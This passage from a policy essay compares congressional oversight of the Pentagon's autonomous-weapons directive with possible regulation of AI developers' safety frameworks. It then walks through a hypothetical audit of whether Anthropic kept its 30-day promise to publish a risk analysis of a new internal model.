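Congress has given itself several ways to monitor the Pentagon's use of Directive 3000.09 that nobody has for AI developers. For example, the Pentagon must notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. A similar rule for developers would require them to notify a regulator whenever they went ahead under an exception in their frameworks, such as Anthropic's exception for cases in which rivals already have a comparable model. The regulator would then know how often companies went ahead because of an exception.

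Congress is also supposed to receive yearly lists of the weapons that officials approved and those they refused. Developers could similarly give a regulator a confidential list of every model that reached a capability threshold, with the date and the decision. The list should include models that the company delayed, restricted or abandoned. A company that had behaved well would have good reason to want these counted.

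AI developers could also be subject to a public tester that is as independent of them as the Pentagon's test office is of the military services that buy weapons. The British and American institutes already do part of this work. But the cuts to the Pentagon's office suggest that legal independence does little good without a protected budget.

An incident register would help most if it included near misses. A regulator that received reports from every developer could see whether the same fault recurred. From 2027 California must publish anonymised summaries of the reports it gets, though the narrow definition of a critical incident will exclude most near misses.

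The comparison with weapons programmes fails in some important ways. The law punishes people who reveal classified military information, but most of an AI developer's secrets are commercial, and a legislature can order the company to disclose them. A future law could therefore open AI companies to much more inspection than weapons programmes allow.

The Pentagon's directive also binds people who did not write it. A project office that skips a review disobeys its superiors, who can stop the project or discipline the staff. At an AI company, the executives who want to release a model usually have a large say in the framework and can propose changing it. SB 53 and the EU's rules partly address this by letting authorities enforce the company's promises, but the company still writes most of those promises.

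Developers are in one respect easier for outsiders to check than armed forces are, because anyone can test a model on the market but hardly anyone outside the armed forces can test a weapon. Regulators could therefore rely on public testing for released models and use their limited inspection powers on internal ones.

### Checking one promise from start to finish

Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days is a good test case. Suppose staff began using a new model on 3 August 2026, and tests on 10 August suggested it was much better at finding security flaws than any earlier model.

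The reviewer first saves a copy of the policy that applies. This is version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, unless Anthropic replaced it before the deadline. The reviewer then decides from the exact wording what starts the 30 days, which might be the first internal use or the day Anthropic had reason to think the risks were greater. The reviewer also writes down in advance what would count as a significantly greater risk, such as a clear rise in the number of serious attacks the model can complete without help.

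The reviewer then asks for:

- a list of all models that staff used that summer, so that Anthropic cannot present only the one it handled well
- access logs showing when staff first used this model
- dated test results for this model and its predecessors
- drafts of the analysis, and messages about when to publish it
- the record of who decided whether the risks were greater

The reviewer can establish the dates from the logs and test results. To understand the judgement about risk, the reviewer separately interviews the testers, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the managers who wanted to use the model. The reviewer should also try to find anyone who disagreed with the decision. If everyone recounts the same arguments in the same words, the reviewer should rely more on messages written at the time.

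| What the evidence shows | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Dated tests show no significant increase in risk | Not triggered |
| The risks were greater and the analysis came out on 1 September | Kept |
| The risks were greater and the analysis came out on 8 September | Broken if the 30 days began with first use, kept if they began with the test results |
| The risks were greater and no analysis came out | Broken |
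| The test results are missing, or the accounts conflict | Unknown |

Suppose Anthropic complied with the 30-day rule by publishing its analysis on 1 September. It might have published then anyway, so the reviewer looks for an earlier plan. If a July schedule put the analysis in October, alongside the public release, and an email of 12 August moved it forward because of the rule, the rule made publication at least a month earlier. It would be a stronger sign of the rule's effect if staff had put off using the model for two weeks because the analysis would not be ready in time, since the delay would have held up their research.

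Anthropic might have published the analysis quickly for other reasons, such as a journalist learning of the model or a customer asking for the analysis. SB 53 would explain a summary sent to the state but not a public document. The reviewer can also look at models that fell just short of the trigger. If Anthropic published analyses of those just as quickly, the 30-day promise probably made little difference. If it took months or published nothing, the promise is the most likely explanation for the difference.
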